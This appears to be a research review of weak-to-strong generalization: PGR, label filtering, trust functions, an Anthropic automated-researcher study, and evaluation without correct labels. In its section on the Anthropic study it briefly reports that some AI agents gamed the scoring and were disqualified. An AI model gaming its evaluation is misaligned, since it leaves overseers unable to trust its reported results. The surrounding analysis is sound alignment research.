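EleutherAI's students often scored below the ceiling, which is the same model's score when trained on correct labels. Correct labels can both draw out what the model already knows and teach it something new, such as how a dataset's annotators decided borderline cases. The gap therefore doesn't prove that basic training failed to draw out some of the model's knowledge.

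Suppose the supervisor scores 75%, the student already knows enough to score 85%, and correct labels would teach it enough to reach 90%, which is the ceiling. A student that used everything it already knew would have a PGR of (85 − 75) / (90 − 75), or 0.67, and better elicitation could not raise it. Burns and colleagues wrote that the ceiling should intuitively correspond to "everything the strong model knows", which is true only if the labels teach nothing new.

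Mallen and Belrose argue that this is roughly right for such tasks. They often saw a model answer new, unrelated questions with some accuracy after fine-tuning on a few dozen or a few hundred examples, which are very unlikely to have taught it the answers. If they are right, a PGR well below 1 does count against EleutherAI's explanation.

A more direct test is to look for a method that gets more out of the same weak labels, and Mallen and Belrose found one that works when labels are scarce. Using EleutherAI's pair of models, they put two weakly labelled examples in front of every question and then fine-tuned as usual. With about 650 weak labels and no correct ones, this raised average accuracy on three datasets from 70% to 75%. With four times the labelling budget, accuracy was 77% with or without the examples. The examples therefore reduce the number of labels needed, but they don't show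 that there is much to gain over ordinary training when labels are plentiful. The log-confidence loss again didn't help, matching ordinary training or scoring a point lower at each of five labelling budgets.

*Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) analyses a probabilistic model of two approaches: training directly on weak labels, and first having the strong model refine them, which resembles EleutherAI's relabelling. Both leave room for improvement, a gap that an idealised procedure could close, but that procedure may not be practical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning.

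### Gains where the two models err differently

The closest follow-up is by Goel and colleagues, who published their study in February 2025. They used EleutherAI's code, with the log-confidence loss, on 12 pairs of newer models and 15 of OpenAI's language tasks. The supervisors had one to three billion parameters and the students seven to nine billion. These are the averages over all 180 runs:

| Model | Accuracy | Difference from the initial student |
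|---|---|---|
| Student before weak-to-strong training | 75.1% | |
| Weak supervisor | 79.2% | +4.1 points |
| Student after weak-to-strong training | 82.5% | +7.4 points |
| Strong ceiling | 86.3% | +11.2 points |
| Estimated limit | 89.2% | +14.1 points |

The PGR of these averages is (7.4 − 4.1) / (11.2 − 4.1), or about 0.46. More than half the gap remained, although part of the gap may come from new learning.

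The last row is based on a different explanation of the gains. A small model fine-tuned on correct labels may have learned things that its larger student has not, and the student can learn them from the weak labels. Goel and colleagues estimated how well a student could do if it combined what the small model had learned with everything the ceiling model had learned. The estimate is generous, because such a student would have to choose the correct answer whenever the two models disagreed.

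To test the idea, they measured how similar the two models' mistakes were, beyond what their accuracies would produce by chance. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of yes-or-no questions and both wrong on 1%, so they agree on 82%. If they actually agree on 91%, they have covered half the distance from chance to perfect agreement, and their similarity is 0.5. (The full measure also uses the models' probabilities.)

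Students gained more on tasks where they were less similar to their supervisors. The correlation was −0.85, but much of it came from differences in accuracy, because a student far behind its supervisor has more to gain and tends to disagree with it more. After controlling for the accuracy gap, the correlation was −0.35. This modest relationship may partly explain why EleutherAI's results varied so much between datasets.

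Goel and colleagues also looked at test questions that only the supervisor or only the ceiling model got right. When only the ceiling was right, the trained student was right 71.9% of the time, which it could not have achieved by copying the supervisor. When only the supervisor was right, the student was right 42.2% of the time. They attribute the 42.2% to knowledge passed on by the supervisor, but some of it is probably luck, since a second ceiling model trained with a different random seed would also avoid some of the first one's mistakes.

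If even part of the transfer is real, EleutherAI's explanation leaves out one source of improvement, because a student with no more knowledge to elicit could still learn from its supervisor. Choosing a supervisor that makes different mistakes might then help more than changing the loss. EleutherAI could not test this with one pair of models.

### A task where basic training left a great deal behind

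Stronger evidence against the explanation came from an Anthropic study in which AI agents searched for better weak-to-strong methods. *Automated Alignment Researchers*, published on 14 April 2026, summarises the study, and Wen, Qiu and colleagues give the technical account in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. The supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, the chat version of EleutherAI's supervisor, and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer, the kind of task on which OpenAI's basic method had done worst.

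Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, sharing findings and code, and reached 0.97. The agents' 800 hours of combined work cost about $18,000.

One of their methods, Overlap Density, is especially relevant to EleutherAI's failed filters. It gives each training example a score based on how well its weak label fits the untrained student's internal representations. The score combines four signals:

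- whether a logistic-regression probe, fitted to other examples, predicts the weak label;
- how many of the example's nearest neighbours have the same weak label;
- how close those neighbours are;
- whether the supervisor was moderately confident, with a probability near 0.89 or 0.11.

The student then trains only on the top-scoring half. This gave a PGR of 0.75, using the same two kinds of probe that had done badly for EleutherAI. Several differences could account for the contrast:

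| | EleutherAI's filters | Overlap Density |
|---|---|---|
| Task | 21 language datasets | Chat preferences |
| Student | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3-4B-Base |
| Share of data kept | Usually 90% | 50% |
| Basis for filtering | One method at a time | Four signals combined |
| Use of test scores | A limited search over settings | Unlimited scoring during development |

Dropping half the data can remove far more of the wrong labels than dropping a tenth. But according to *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025), simply removing wrong labels can leave a poorer set of questions, so that the student generalises badly to hard ones. The paper's two-stage method improves both the labels and the questions, and it reached a PGR of up to 1 with some models on two mathematics benchmarks.

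The most serious reservation is in the last row of the table. The agents never saw the correct labels directly, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked and receive a PGR each time. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this effectively turned "our test set" into "a validation set". A method that wins after hundreds of hours of this feedback has benefited from ground truth, even if the student trained only on weak labels. Some agents also gamed the scoring, and the researchers disqualified those entries.

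Tests on other tasks are therefore more informative than the 0.97. The researchers allowed new settings for these tests but no changes to the methods. The agents' best method reached 0.94 on judging mathematical answers and 0.47 on judging code, where most of the human-tuned baselines reached about 0.2. The agents' second method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code. It relied on the student's judgments before training, which were much weaker for code.

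Wen and colleagues also tested one method on Claude Sonnet 4, a far larger model, using Anthropic's production training system. The method had scored 0.78 in the main experiment and resembles a practical version of EleutherAI's Bayesian account. It treats the untrained student's judgments as a prior, estimates when the supervisor is likely to be wrong, and combines the two into new labels. The gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. The team attributed the small gain to the way it had asked the model for its judgments, which produced only a weak signal, and had not yet tried richer ways of asking.

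So on chat preferences, basic training fell far short of drawing out everything the strong model could do. EleutherAI offered its explanation only for its own language datasets, so the Anthropic study doesn't refute it. But the result makes it risky to extend that explanation to preference data, which is closer to what developers would use for alignment.

### Learning which labels to trust

The next study, *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026), used tasks much closer to EleutherAI's. It trained a small network to estimate whether each weak label is correct from the supervisor's internal activations at the end of its answer. The network learns from a dataset with correct labels, here the general-knowledge test MMLU, and then scores weak labels on other datasets where it has no correct labels. The student trains only on the highest-scoring labels.

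The researchers tested this on five sets of multiple-choice questions, including SciQ. The results for two of the larger students show how much the choice of labels can matter:

| Student and supervisor | Untrained student | Random weak labels | Trusted weak labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-13B, supervised by OLMo2-1B | 73.8% | 74.7% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, supervised by Qwen3-0.6B | 77.3% | 83.8% | 84.9% | 85.2% |

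Training on randomly chosen weak labels gave OLMo2-13B only 12% of the improvement that correct labels gave, while trusted labels gave it 96%. These percentages measure improvement over the untrained student, so they are not PGR values. PGR would be misleading here because the supervisors were not fine-tuned and scored far below their students. With OLMo2-1B's score of 43.1% as the baseline, the untrained 13B student would already have a PGR of about 0.8.

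In five of the eight pairings, students trained on trusted labels were statistically indistinguishable from those trained on correct labels, and in one they were better. On competition mathematics, the method recovered 89% to 92% of the improvement.

With chess puzzles, the researchers also built a chain in which each student supervised the next. The final student, Qwen3-14B, solved 48.2% of the puzzles, compared with 44.1% when the smallest model supervised it directly. Without the filter, the chain only raised the score from 38.1% to 39.1%. EleutherAI's repeated relabelling used no larger models and no outside check on the labels, so its failure is weak evidence about chains like this one.

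The OLMo2 result is hard to reconcile with the idea that basic training draws out nearly all of the student's ability on such tasks. The student nearly matched ground-truth training without seeing any correct labels for the target datasets. However, its untrained supervisor probably gave much worse labels than EleutherAI's fine-tuned one, so a filter had more bad labels to remove.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues also gave their trust function correct labels from a related dataset. EleutherAI fitted its probes to the weak labels, so the probes could only detect wrong labels from the pattern of the labels themselves. The trust function worked less well when the task format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess. It also needs access to the supervisor's activations, which developers would have if the supervisor were a weaker AI model but not if it were a person.

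### Choosing a method without the right answers

Because its results varied so much, EleutherAI concluded that people supervising superhuman models would need the equivalent of a validation set, with labels more reliable than ordinary human judgment. This argument doesn't depend on whether basic training had already drawn out everything the strong model could do.

Weak-to-strong training methods work in some settings and fail in others. The log-confidence loss helped OpenAI's largest students on language tasks but not on chess, and the agents' second method helped on mathematics but did harm on code. Developers therefore have to choose a method for each task, and to choose well they need to know which resulting model is more accurate. On tasks beyond human ability, they lack the labels that would show this. Weak-to-strong training might still produce a good model there, but developers would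 need another way to tell whether it had.

*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) proves that, in general, they could not choose by studying the weak labels and the trained students, however closely they looked. A simplified version of the paper's example shows why. Let u, z and v be three independent features of a question, each either +1 or −1. The supervisor's label is 2u + z + v. The student can represent only u and z, so it learns 2u + z.

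If the truth is u/2 + v, the supervisor's mean squared error is 3.25 and the student's is 4.25, so training on the weak labels increased the error. If the truth is −u/2 − v, the errors are 11.25 and 8.25, so training reduced it. The questions, the weak labels and the trained student are identical in both cases, so we could not tell which case is real by collecting more unlabelled data.

A limited number of correct labels would help determine how much weight to give each supervisor. Li and Cai show that with m supervisors and n correct labels, the expected loss from weighting the supervisors wrongly is at most proportional to (m − 1)/n, however large the student is. Their proofs cover only simple students whose predictions depend linearly on the labels, and their experiments use synthetic data. Their work is also about choosing supervisors rather than training methods, but in both cases only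 correct labels can show which of two disagreeing models is better.

In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) studied methods that steer a model with no labels, or with labels only for easy examples. They tested these methods under three conditions that ordinary benchmarks leave out: data with a conspicuous feature unrelated to the truth, training sets with very few examples of one class, and questions with no objective answer. No method was reliable under all three.

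In one test, the model labelled examples using its own labels from the previous round. On questions about political values, it eventually classified all the liberal answers as correct. EleutherAI had expected a similar drift from many rounds of relabelling. Canavan and colleagues did not test weak-to-strong methods or fine-tuning, so their results don't show that weak-to-strong training would fail in the same way. Weak labels give the student at least some indication of which concept its supervisors mean. But the warning about evaluation applies to both: without correct labels to check against, a failure can stay "silent" until it does serious damage.

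### How developers might check anyway

One answer is to make better labels. Scalable oversight could help people judge a small set of difficult cases more carefully than they could judge a whole training set, and a small set might be enough. Mallen and Belrose assumed that a correct label costs ten times as much as a weak one, and found that at medium budgets the best results came from training on many weak labels and then on a few correct ones. In a separate test on MMLU, 256 or 1,024 correct labels did not reliably elicit Llama 3 8B's knowledge but did elicit most of the 70B version's, so larger models may need fewer correct labels.

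The labels don't have to be perfect either, provided their errors are unrelated to the models' errors. Suppose 20% of the validation labels on a yes-or-no task are wrong at random. A model with a true accuracy of 90% would appear to score 74%, and one with 80% would appear to score 68%. The gap shrinks, but the better model still scores higher. If the validation labels instead contain the same mistakes as the training labels, the model that copies those mistakes most closely may score highest. Oversight that makes people more accurate overall but doesn't correct their shared blind spots would not solve this problem.

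Developers could also choose a method on tasks they can check and then use it on tasks they cannot. Chen and colleagues did a version of this in their work on alignment failures, where they hid one benchmark from their agents, used it to choose among the leading methods, and then tested the chosen method with separate behavioural audits and on larger models. Testing on several domains would have shown that the weak-to-strong method that worked on mathematics failed on code. But checkable and uncheckable tasks may differ more than mathematics and code do, and nobody can measure that difference directly.

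Burns and colleagues at OpenAI presented their methods as "proofs-of-concept" and did not recommend deploying them. They wanted to show that researchers could make progress on the problem with present-day models, and EleutherAI's negative results don't contradict that. The later successes support OpenAI's claim that better methods exist, but the best of them relied on ground truth, either through the agents' repeated test scores or through the labelled data used to train the trust function.
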